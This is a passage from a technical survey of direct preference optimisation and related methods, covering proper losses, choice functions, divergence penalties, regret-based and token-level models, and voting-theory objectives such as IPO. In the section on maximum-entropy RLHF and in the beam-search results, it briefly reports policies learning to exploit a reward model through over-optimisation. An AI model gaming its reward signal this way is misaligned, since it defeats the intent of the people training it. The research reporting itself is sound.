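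In the earlier example, 60% of annotators prefer A to either rival, but the fit ranks B first because B beats C so often. If the dataset also contains three copies of A, and annotators again compare all pairs equally often, A's fitted chance against B rises from 43% to 52%, which puts A first even though nobody's opinion has changed. To correct for this, Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to responses that resemble others in the dataset.

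The reference policy gives DPO some protection of a different kind. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), so if ten equally good paraphrases divide one response's reference probability among them, they also divide its final probability. Methods that score responses by log-probability alone lack this protection. Xu and colleagues analyse one such method, inclusive learning, in a case with 10 responses of the majority's kind and 100 of the minority's. With unlimited data, the trained policy gives the majority's kind a total probability of only 15/115, or 13%.

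### Proper losses and the three free parts

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, ask how much of DPO can change while a theory of choice still supports it. They start from Leonard Savage's 1971 theory of probability forecasts. Suppose an event has probability p and a forecaster reports q. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when q = p, so honest forecasts do best. The logarithmic loss, which equals −log q if the event happens and −log(1 − q) if it does not, is proper. So is the squared loss, which equals (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not.

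The expected cost of a wrong forecast, over and above that of the right one, is always a Bregman divergence. For a convex function φ, this is

D(p ‖ q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − (p − q) φ′(q),

the height of φ at p above its tangent line at q. The logarithmic loss gives the KL divergence and the squared loss gives (p − q)². Forecasting 60% for an event with probability 80% therefore costs an extra 0.092 under the logarithmic loss and 0.04 under the squared loss. The same definitions work for distributions over many outcomes, such as policies.

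Zhou and colleagues then separate DPO into three parts:

| Part | In DPO | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving π_ref | KL divergence | Any Bregman divergence |
| Choice function F | Logistic function | Any strictly increasing F from scores to probabilities, with F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1 |
| Loss on the margin u | log(1 + e^(−u)) | Any strictly decreasing function |

The condition on the penalty comes from considering a second round of training that starts from the policy the first round produced. The best reference for a policy should be that policy itself, whatever the rewards in the next round. This requires a proper loss, and the resulting penalty is a Bregman divergence.

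For the choice function, they adapt a theorem from the mathematical psychology of Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne (1974). If choices satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility U such that

p(y ≻ y′|x) = F(U(x, y) − U(x, y′)).

The main axiom, monotonicity, concerns strengths of preference. If people prefer A to B at least as strongly as D to E, and B to C at least as strongly as E to F, they must prefer A to C at least as strongly as D to F. The original theorem also requires a continuum of options, which a finite set of responses does not provide. Zhou and colleagues fill the gaps with lotteries, in which chance decides which of two responses the annotator sees. If one response beats y 30% of the time and another beats it 70%, an even lottery between them beats y 50% of the time.

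Bradley–Terry itself conflicts with the axioms once lotteries are included. Take responses with rewards of 5, 1, −1 and −5. An even lottery between the best and the worst loses to the response with reward 1 about 51% of the time, and beats the one with reward −1 about 51% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the response with reward 1 beats the one with reward −1 88% of the time. By monotonicity, whenever one response beats a second 51% of the time and the second beats a third 51% of the time, the first must then beat the third at least 88% of the time, but Bradley–Terry gives 52%. Other mixing proportions lead to the same conflict if the rewards are spread widely enough. The axioms are therefore a doubtful foundation for DPO, but one can assume the formula with F and U directly, and the results about losses do not depend on the lotteries.

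The condition F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1 allows abstention, since any shortfall from 1 is the probability that the annotator declines to choose. Zhou and colleagues want to allow for pairs that are too different to compare, such as two candidates for a keynote speech with very different careers. In their formula, however, the chance of abstaining depends only on the gap in utility. Another axiom rules out abstention between an option and itself, which makes F(0) one half. Annotators therefore never abstain when two different responses are equally good, even though abstention seems more likely then than when one response is much better.

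SimPO's loss is a simple example of the problem. It subtracts a constant γ from the margin, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as the choice function σ(z − γ). Under this function, when γ is 1 and two responses are equally good, each wins 27% of the time and annotators abstain 46% of the time. This is plausible, but it violates the axiom about identical options. DPO's usual datasets record only winners and losers, so they cannot be used to test either account.

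### Any loss with any choice function

The main result of Zhou and colleagues, Theorem 4.3, states that any strictly decreasing loss on the margin can go with any strictly increasing choice function. The proof constructs the proper loss that connects them. Let q = F(u) be the model's probability that y beats y′, and let f(u) be the chosen loss when y wins. Written as a function of q, this is ℓ_win(q) = f(F⁻¹(q)). The construction then chooses a loss for the case where y′ wins so that

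ℓ_lose′(q) = −(q/(1 − q)) ℓ_win′(q).

If the true probability is p, the slope of the expected loss is ℓ_win′(q) × (p − q)/(1 − q). Since ℓ_win falls as q rises, this slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected loss is lowest at q = p.

DPO-style training never uses the constructed ℓ_lose. When y′ wins, it applies the same loss f to the reversed margin, so the loss is f(−u). Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that developers can ignore the model of human choice is therefore too strong.

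With the exponential loss, e^(−u), and the logistic choice function, the construction gives a loss of e^(−u) when y wins and u when y′ wins. If 80% of annotators prefer y, the expected loss 0.8e^(−u) + 0.2u is lowest at a margin of u = log 4, which the logistic function correctly converts to 80%. Ordinary training instead uses a loss of e^u when y′ wins, so the best margin is 0.69, which the logistic function converts to 67%. A developer could use both halves of the constructed loss by applying it to each comparison twice, the second time with y and y′ swapped, and adding the results. When y wins, the total is e^(−u) − u. This is the KLIEP loss that Kim and colleagues tested, and its optimum is the same as DPO's.

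Each loss, used in the ordinary way, therefore determines its own choice function. This function is σ(u) for the logistic loss, σ(2u) for the exponential loss, and the linear function (1 + u)/2 for the squared loss when the margin u is between −1 and 1. The margins imply correct preference probabilities only with the F that matches the loss.

The theorem also doesn't require the loss f to be convex. In the usual theory of classification, losses are convex because the loss itself fixes F. When F is free, it can compensate for non-convexity in f, and the proof needs only that f decreases. To test this, Zhou and colleagues altered the exponential loss so that it levels off at a constant a for large negative margins. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the altered loss and another copy on the original, then compared their responses. Averaged over two runs, the model trained on the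 altered loss won 53.0% of comparisons with a = 3, 54.5% with a = 6 and 44.6% with a = 10, which is too little evidence to show a benefit.

Convexity is useful in training, though, because it keeps the margin finite when annotators disagree. A non-negative convex loss that falls as the margin rises must grow without limit as the margin falls, so even a small minority who prefer the other response eventually stop the margin from growing. A loss that levels off does not guarantee this. With a = 3, the population loss has no finite optimum once more than 69% of annotators prefer the same response, and training pushes the margin up indefinitely.

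DPO's logarithmic loss is separable, meaning that the loss for an outcome depends only on the probability given to that outcome. With three or more outcomes, no other proper loss has this property, apart from changes of scale and added constants (Theorem 5.1, versions of which go back to the 1950s). If the loss for outcome i is ℓ_i(q_i), then reporting the true probabilities p_i minimizes expected loss only if p_i ℓ_i′(p_i) is the same for every outcome. We can hold one probability fixed while varying two others, so this common value must be a constant, and ℓ_i(p_i) must be a multiple of −log p_i plus a constant.

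In DPO, separability means that the implicit reward of a response depends only on that response's probabilities. Zhou and colleagues show that some non-separable losses are almost as convenient, because the terms for all other responses cancel in the difference between two rewards. ORPO, which compares log-odds instead of log-probabilities, has this form.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, had already replaced the KL penalty with others from a different family, the f-divergences. To avoid confusion with the loss f, write such a penalty as the average of g(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the reference policy, where g is convex. At the optimum, every response with a positive probability satisfies

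r(x, y) = λ(x) + β g′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The number λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels from reward differences just as β log Z(x) does in DPO. For DPO's penalty, g(t) is t log t and g′(t) is log t + 1. Bregman penalties work similarly, but the difference between the derivatives of φ at the two policies replaces g′.

The equation can fail for a response whose optimal probability is zero, because the policy does not show how far the reward falls below the level needed for a positive probability. Wang and colleagues therefore require that g′ be invertible and undefined at zero. Forward KL (the average of log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy), the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the α-divergences for α between 0 and 1 meet this condition, but the chi-squared and total-variation penalties do not.

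The table shows three penalties applied to the example with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, log 2 and log 4.

| Penalty | g′(t) | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (DPO) | log t + 1 | (0.263, 0.316, 0.421) | (0.000002, 0.001, 0.999) |
| Forward KL | −1/t | (0.275, 0.266, 0.460) | (0.036, 0.042, 0.922) |
| Chi-squared | 2(t − 1) | (0.379, 0.331, 0.290) | (0, 0.184, 0.816) |

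Under forward KL at β = 1, g′ is −0.2/0.460 = −0.435 for the third response and −0.5/0.275, or about −1.821, for the first. These values differ by log 4, so the formula recovers the 80% preference. It also does so under chi-squared at β = 1. At β = 0.1, however, chi-squared gives the first response a probability of zero, and the formula then implies a reward gap of 0.82 and a preference of 69% instead of 80%.

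The choice of penalty matters a lot when β is small. The first response has a probability of about two in a million under DPO's penalty, but almost 4% under forward KL. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast when they trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data. DPO's penalty gave an accuracy of 67.2% and an entropy, a measure of variety, of 12.25. Forward KL gave 54.3% and 13.01, while Jensen–Shannon was close to DPO, with 66.8% and 12.31. These figures do not show which penalty is best when each has a well-chosen β, because the same β restrains the policy very differently under different penalties.

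Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover Wang and colleagues' method, even though the normalising term also cancels in that method. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes later variants, including one that splits the KL penalty into entropy and cross-entropy terms and another that uses chi-squared divergence as a stronger restraint against over-optimisation.

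### Whether people choose this way

A theorem that pairs every loss with every choice function can't show that people use any particular choice function. It does show that a loss picked for other reasons can still be consistent with some theory of choice. It also means that a loss that trains good models is not evidence for the choice function used to derive it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats Bradley–Terry as only a local approximation, useful because it gives a simple loss. Lambert also calls it an approximation that often works well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that people depart from their own best choices in more ways than random noise can describe.

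The best direct evidence on fit comes from Makur and Singh, who tested both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone on the LMSYS leaderboard, where people compare chatbots' answers. They fitted each model to half of the comparisons and measured how far its predictions were from the other half. They then checked whether this discrepancy exceeded the 95th percentile of discrepancies in data simulated from the model. It did in only about 10% of random splits for small groups of the most frequently compared chatbots, but in about 60% for the top 21. Both models fitted groups of about nine chatbots well.

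This test compares whole chatbots, whereas DPO applies the model to responses to the same prompt. The test's results average over many prompts, so a good fit would not imply a good fit among responses to one prompt. Makur and Singh also recorded which answer appeared first. Neither model allows for an advantage from appearing first, so a tendency to favor the first answer would count as misfit even if people's underlying preferences followed Bradley–Terry. The test also detects misfit but does not measure how much it would change a trained policy. A closer test would compare responses to the same prompt, with many annotators for each pair.

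How well a model fits may also depend on how developers ask the question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short stretches of a vehicle's path in a simple driving game. Training people in a particular preference model brought their choices much closer to it, and in some settings rewording the question alone had a significant effect. The candidate models all used the logistic function but differed in what they assumed people were comparing, such as the reward collected along the path or the quality of the decisions. These models largely coincide for single responses to a prompt.

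## Comparisons of sequences of actions

DPO treats a whole response as one action, although a language model generates it one token at a time. Researchers who trained robots from comparisons had to handle sequences from the start because people compared clips of movement. Their theory gives a second derivation of DPO and shows how much DPO depends on comparing complete responses to the same prompt.

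### Values and advantages

In the theory of sequential decisions, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The value V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy can expect from state s onwards. The action value Q*(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a first and follows the best policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference,

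A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also pays the agent for keeping its behaviour varied. At each step the agent receives r(s, a) − α log π(a|s), where α sets the size of the bonus. In every state it then faces the same problem as in the single-step derivation of DPO, with Q* in place of the reward and no reference policy. The solution has the same exponential form:

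π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q*(s, b)/α).

The value V*(s) is now α times the logarithm of the denominator, so taking logarithms gives

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s).

Brian Ziebart derived this identity in 2010. Computing an advantage normally requires accounting for everything that could happen later, but the identity gives it directly from the optimal policy's probabilities. If a KL penalty with weight β replaces the bonus, the identity becomes A*(s, a) = β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), which has the form of DPO's implicit reward.

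Suppose the three responses in the earlier example, with rewards of 0, log 2 and log 4, are the sequences A, BC and BD, where each letter is one token. The reference policy starts with A or B equally often and follows B with C 60% of the time and D 40% of the time, so the responses have the same probabilities as before (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2). The reward arrives with the last token, and β is 1.

| Token | π_ref | π* | Advantage |
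|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.263 | −0.642 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.737 | 0.388 |
| C, after B | 0.6 | 0.429 | −0.336 |
| D, after B | 0.4 | 0.571 | 0.357 |

B has no reward of its own, but it has a positive advantage because it leads to the two better responses. The advantages of B and D add up to 0.744, the implicit reward of the third response.

### Learning policies directly before DPO

Christiano and colleagues learned a reward first and a policy second, but others had already tried to learn a policy without learning a reward. In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli kept a probability distribution over the parameters of an unknown target policy. An expert compared two short runs that began in the same state, and the researchers assumed that the expert would tend to choose the run closer to what the target policy would do. They used Bayes' rule to update the distribution after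 each answer. A 2017 survey by Christian Wirth and colleagues sorted methods of learning from comparisons by what they learn: a policy, a model of which actions people prefer in each state, or a utility function such as a reward. Wilson's method belongs to the first class and two-stage RLHF to the third.

Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh came closer to DPO with a method that appeared in May 2023, the same month as DPO. If the state and action determine the next state, s′, the definition of Q* can be rearranged to r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s′), so a network that learns Q* removes the need for a separate reward network. They fitted this expression to the comparisons. Their method still needed a loop of reinforcement learning, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) noted in *From r to Q*. Gaon An and colleagues avoided the loop in another 2023 method by scoring each segment by how far its actions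 were from those the policy would choose.

DPO added an exact link between the score and the KL-regularised objective. The derivation was easy because it involved a single action with no later states. With longer sequences, one also has to decide what people are judging when they compare two stretches of behaviour.

### Summed reward or regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people add up the rewards within each clip and apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes, this regret is

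V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)].

For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One segment takes two steps towards the goal and the other takes two steps away, and neither reaches it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people choose each segment half the time. The first segment has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started. The regret model therefore predicts that people choose the first segment with probability σ(4), or about 98%.

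To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and payoffs of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and had them compare short segments. After removing participants who seemed to misunderstand the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The regret model fit these choices better, with an average logistic loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. But neither model predicted individual choices well, since the typical probability assigned to the actual choice was 57% under the regret model and 54% under the summed-reward model. Policies trained with the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often when data were scarce, but with the larger training sets, policies trained with either model always reached it.

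Every move in the game had a predictable outcome, so the study could not show how people treat luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues distinguish the regret model from a third model, in which people judge how much a segment improved the agent's prospects, including improvements due to chance. The two models differ only when outcomes are random. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has improved their prospects, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision, and under the regret model people judge the decision.

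Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments identify the optimal policies if people judge by regret, but not necessarily if they judge by summed reward. In the example with the goal, adding 2 to every reward changes the reward per step from −1 to +1, so the best policy avoids the goal forever. Yet the predicted preferences between segments of equal length stay the same. This particular problem does not arise for complete responses of different lengths, because adding a constant to every token's reward would shift the predicted preferences towards longer or shorter responses.

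The two models make the same predictions for DPO's data. Two responses to the same prompt start from the same state, appending a token is deterministic, and nothing follows the end of a response, so V*(end) is zero. The regret of a response is then V*(start) minus its total reward, and V*(start) cancels when the two responses are compared. DPO is therefore compatible with both accounts of how annotators choose.

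In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if people judge by regret but developers fit a reward. The loss has the same form in both cases, so the fitted "reward" is an estimate of the optimal advantage. Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the best action in every state earns zero and all others earn less. This may explain why reward learning works well even when its model of how people judge is wrong.

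However, estimation errors can give a positive total reward to a sequence of actions that returns to its starting state. An agent can then keep collecting reward by repeating the sequence. A language model cannot exploit such a loop, because each new token creates a state it has not been in before.

The advantage is an example of reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. They showed that replacing r(s, a) with

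r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any function Φ of the state. Along a sequence, each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. Setting Φ to V* gives the advantage. Ng and colleagues recommended this choice because it makes the rest of the learning problem especially easy: the immediate reward already shows which action is best.

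### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, combined the regret model with Ziebart's identity. Under the regret model, the probability of preferring one segment to another depends on the difference between their total advantages. Replacing each advantage with α log π gives a loss on the policy alone:

L(π) = −E[ log σ( α Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t⁺|s_t⁺) − α Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t⁻|s_t⁻) ) ].

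The plus sign marks the preferred segment, the minus sign marks the rejected one, and γ is a discount factor that can give later steps less weight. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) needs no reward model, value function or reinforcement learning. It also works when actions have random outcomes, because the advantage averages over them.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that CPL recovers the optimal policy for the expert's reward if the regret model generates an unlimited number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the policy class can represent this optimum and that the data cover every possible pair of segments. A perfect fit then reproduces all the preference probabilities, which fixes the differences between the segments' total advantages. These differences determine the policy, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to one.

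By Proposition 1, the advantage function that CPL learns from any amount of data is the optimal advantage function for some reward. A policy π is optimal for the reward α log π(a|s), just as every DPO policy is optimal for its implicit reward. This guarantee is modest, because it also holds for an untrained policy.

The regret in CPL also differs from the regret that Knox and colleagues tested on people. If two actions are equally good and all others are terrible, the ordinary advantage of each good action is zero, but its maximum-entropy advantage is α log ½, or about −0.69α. Without discounting, a perfect segment of 64 steps has a total advantage of about −44α if two good actions are available at every step, and near zero if only one is. CPL's model predicts a strong preference for the second segment, although neither contains a mistake, so the evidence from the delivery game supports this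 model only indirectly.

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. They recorded policies that succeeded about half the time, cut the recordings into 64-step segments and labelled pairs by regret, which they estimated with a fully trained expert policy. The main baseline, P-IQL, learned a reward from the same labels and then applied offline reinforcement learning. With the positions of the arm and objects as input, CPL did better than the baselines on five of the six tasks. With only images as input, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on a fifth when the data contained many comparisons per segment, but the two were about equal when there were few. CPL trained in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million for P-IQL. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, even with 3.84 million additional steps of interaction.

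The labels followed the model of preference that CPL assumes, so these results are stronger evidence about optimisation than about people. Hejna and colleagues also used a few hundred real human preferences on simulated walking and hopping, and added further choices predicted by a model. CPL scored 109.1 on one hopping dataset, compared with 88.6 for P-IQL, but 48.3 on one walking dataset, compared with 71.6 for P-IQL. They suspect that the walking labels did not follow regret, because one person had produced them using rules planned in advance.

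DPO is CPL with a reference policy and one-step segments that start from the same state. With a single action, the advantage is r(x, y) − V*(x), and V*(x) cancels when the two responses are compared. Applying the KL form of Ziebart's identity then gives the DPO loss. Keeping the reference policy but allowing longer segments gives a multi-step version of DPO, which Hejna and colleagues believed nobody had considered.

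Without the reference policy, the single-step loss becomes −log σ(α log π(y_w|x) − α log π(y_l|x)). Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, identify this as the core of SimPO, which adds a fixed margin and divides each log-probability by the response's length. They also optimised the maximum-entropy objective online, with Pythia models generating summaries and a reward model scoring them. At a learning rate that worked for KL-penalised training, models of all three sizes learned to exploit the reward model. A lower rate made the 1-billion-parameter model stable, but it did equally well with no entropy bonus. These were single runs, but they suggest that an entropy bonus does not protect against reward-model exploitation as a reference policy does, even though the two derivations are almost identical.

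### DPO one token at a time

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the DPO loss can be written as a sum over tokens without changing its value. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues used the theory of values and advantages to interpret the terms of this sum. For an optimal policy, each token satisfies

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

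Summing this over a response cancels the intermediate values, and the value after the last token is zero, so the total reward is V*(x) plus β times the sum of the log-ratios. V*(x) is β log Z(x), which cancels as it did in the single-step derivation.

The right-hand side is also the original reward after shaping with V*. Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper therefore extends the original DPO paper's equivalence classes to token-level rewards, where two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by shaping. Every class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), so DPO can represent the preferences that any token-level reward produces.

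Even under the theorem, comparisons do not reveal the reward of each token, because annotators judge complete responses and their choices depend only on total rewards. Two token-level rewards that give every complete response the same total differ only by shaping. Each state in a text has only one possible history, so Φ(s) can be defined as the difference between the two rewards accumulated on the way to s. In the example, a reward of log 2 for the token B and log 2 for D would produce the same preferences as a reward of log 4 for D alone, provided that C then received no reward. DPO's token scores are the same under both rewards, because they are advantages and depend on what the policy can still achieve after each token.

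These scores may still be useful for locating mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from "entry level" to "management". A model trained with DPO gave the altered words noticeably different scores from the rest, although its training labels applied only to whole summaries. They showed a few examples and did not measure how often the scores identify the right words.

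Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. Divyansh Garg and colleagues had already used the relation between Q* and the reward to learn from demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues work backwards from the ends of responses to prove that, for text, each token-level reward corresponds to exactly one Q*. A language model's logits, its outputs before normalisation, can therefore serve as the Q* of some reward. Adding a constant to all the logits in one state changes Q* and the reward but not the policy, which is the same freedom that shaping gives.

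The values cancel only when outcomes are deterministic. When outcomes are random, Q* contains the expected value of the next state, but the recorded sequence contains the state that actually occurred. The difference between the expected value and that state's value is due to luck and does not cancel. For example, suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. Someone who judges by total reward will nearly always prefer the recording of a win to the recording of a loss. But both recordings contain the same action, so a policy's log-ratio is the same for both, and a DPO-style loss gives each an equal chance of being preferred. This is correct only if people judge decisions by regret. The same problem arises when DPO is applied to conversations or web searches, where the user or the web supplies part of the sequence.

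The token-level reading also connects DPO with search. Several methods improve a model's output by searching for the continuation with the highest reward plus estimated future value. If the policy is exactly optimal and the reward includes β log π_ref, this is equivalent to searching for the most probable continuation. Rafailov and colleagues tried this on Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, using beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15%, but more beams made the summaries much longer and worse, which the researchers interpret as over-optimisation of the learned reward.

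They also explain why preferred responses often become less probable during training. The implicit reward, averaged over responses from the reference policy, equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ (−0.157 in the example). If fine-tuning has already matched the reference policy to the distribution of preferred responses, the average log-probability of those responses must therefore fall. The argument is sound and holds for whole responses, without reference to tokens. It does not show how far the probability will fall or which responses will become more probable.

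### The policy that produced the data

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) objects that CPL and DPO ignore which policy produced the behaviour being compared. It distinguishes the optimal advantage, which assumes that the agent will act optimally after the current action, from a stricter notion of regret, defined as V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a). Here Q^μ is the expected total reward if the agent continues with μ, the behaviour policy that generated the data. By this definition, CPL treats every segment as if the optimal policy had produced it. The paper calls the resulting error likelihood mismatch.

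In an example from Cho and colleagues, an optimal policy does best by going through one state, while a weaker policy does better by going through another. If the segments are not labelled with the policy that produced them, a learner gets contradictory evidence about the two states. It may attribute the contradiction to chance and model the environment incorrectly. Cho and colleagues therefore label each segment with its policy and subtract from its score the expected KL divergence of the behaviour policy from the optimal policy over the remaining steps.

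Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. With a reference policy, the score of an action becomes

β [ log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − D ],

where D is the corresponding sum of later divergences. In the example, the token B has a score of 0.388 if the optimal policy will write the next token. If the reference policy will write it, D is 0.059 and the score falls to 0.329.

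The objection is weak against ordinary DPO. If the whole response is one action, no steps remain after it, so D is zero and the score doesn't depend on which model wrote the response. Applying the correction to each token of a finished response would give two identical responses different scores if different models had written them, even though an annotator who has read both to the end has no reason to rate them differently.

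The assumption of optimal continuation matters more for unfinished reasoning. Kim and colleagues consider datasets where annotators or programs compare partial solutions to a problem. Commonly, a model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of correct answers becomes the label for that step. This label measures how well that model continues from the step. A promising step can get a low label because the model often fails to finish the argument, and a loss that assumes optimal continuation will then penalise the step for the model's weakness. Kim and colleagues report consistent gains from their correction on mathematical reasoning and human preference benchmarks.

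## When no single reward explains the preferences

A reward function puts the responses to a prompt in a single order, but some sets of preferences do not fit any order. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each time with two thirds of the vote. No reward function can match these majorities, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the three responses the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair.

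*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological evidence that even individuals sometimes have cyclic preferences, and argues that cycles become more likely when developers pool the preferences of many annotators.

When annotators disagree, there may be no reward function that fits their preferences, even if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C, so the majority's order is A, B, C. But if A had a higher reward than B, annotators would have to prefer A to C more often than they prefer B to C, and they prefer A to C only 60% of the time.

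### Condorcet, Borda and von Neumann winners

Voting theorists have long disagreed about who should win such an election. In the 1780s the Marquis de Condorcet favoured the candidate who beats every rival head to head. This candidate is now called the Condorcet winner, and in the 60–40 example it is A. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda gave a candidate one point each time a voter ranked them above a rival. With 100 voters, B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40, so B wins.

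Borda's points count pairwise wins. The Borda score used here applies the same idea to sampled comparisons. It is the average probability that a response beats an opponent drawn from the sampling distribution μ, with a response given an even chance against itself.

When preferences form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner, but a lottery over the options can take the winner's place. In the three-way cycle, choosing A, B or C with equal probability wins half the time against any opponent. A lottery that beats or ties every other lottery is called a von Neumann winner, and John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery, following Peter Fishburn's 1984 work. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it.

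The name "von Neumann winner" comes from research on dueling bandits, which Yisong Yue and colleagues introduced in 2009. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an option and observes its payoff. In a dueling bandit problem, it chooses two options and observes only which one wins. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) let the best choice depend on context, as a good response depends on the prompt. They aimed for the von Neumann winner instead of the Condorcet winner, the usual goal in earlier work, because the Condorcet winner requires strong assumptions. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes one of their algorithms as running two independent copies of a bandit algorithm against each other. A dueling bandit learner chooses what to compare next, whereas DPO has to use the comparisons already in its dataset.

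### An objective written in terms of preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed an objective, ΨPO, that uses preference probabilities directly and does not assume a reward. For one prompt, it is

E[ Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Averaging over y′ leaves one number for each response,

g(y) = E_{y′∼μ}[ Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) ].

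The objective is therefore the KL-regularised objective with g as the reward, and its optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β).

Proposition 1 of "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" covers the case where Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a term that does not depend on y, so ΨPO has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

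This equivalence holds only if the Bradley–Terry model is true. In the 60–40 example, everyone prefers B to C, so the log-odds and g(B) are both infinite. DPO minimises a different quantity, and with equally frequent comparisons its fitted reward for B is only 0.31 above the reward for A.

Choosing Ψ(q) = q instead gives Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Now g(y) is the Borda score, which lies between 0 and 1, so even a unanimous preference cannot produce an infinite reward. For two responses with μ and π_ref uniform, if everyone prefers the first, the Borda scores are 3/4 and 1/4. The optimal policy then gives the first response with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 0.1.

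Developers do not need to estimate Borda scores to use IPO. For each labelled pair, let ρ be the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The IPO loss is the average of

( ρ − 1/(2β) )².

(Here β is the weight on the KL divergence, which is half the β in the earlier table of classification losses.)

If a share p of annotators prefer y to y′, the loss on that pair alone is lowest when y's log-ratio exceeds that of y′ by (p − ½)/β. Every pair thus has its own target, and the targets can conflict. In the 60–40 example with β = 1, they are 0.1 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.1 for A over C, but the first two add up to 0.6. The squared loss finds a compromise by least squares. Write s(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and B(y) for the Borda score. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, setting the derivative of the population loss to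 zero gives

Σ_{y′} μ(y′) [ s(y) − s(y′) ] = [ B(y) − ½ ] / β.

The left side is s(y) minus an average that is the same for every response, so s(y) is B(y)/β plus a constant. This s is the optimum of the IPO objective.

The uniqueness theorem (Theorem 2) states that the population loss has no other local or global minimum if μ, π_ref and the policy all give positive probability to the same responses. The loss is a quadratic function of the policy's logits and is flat only in the direction that adds the same constant to every logit, which leaves the policy unchanged.

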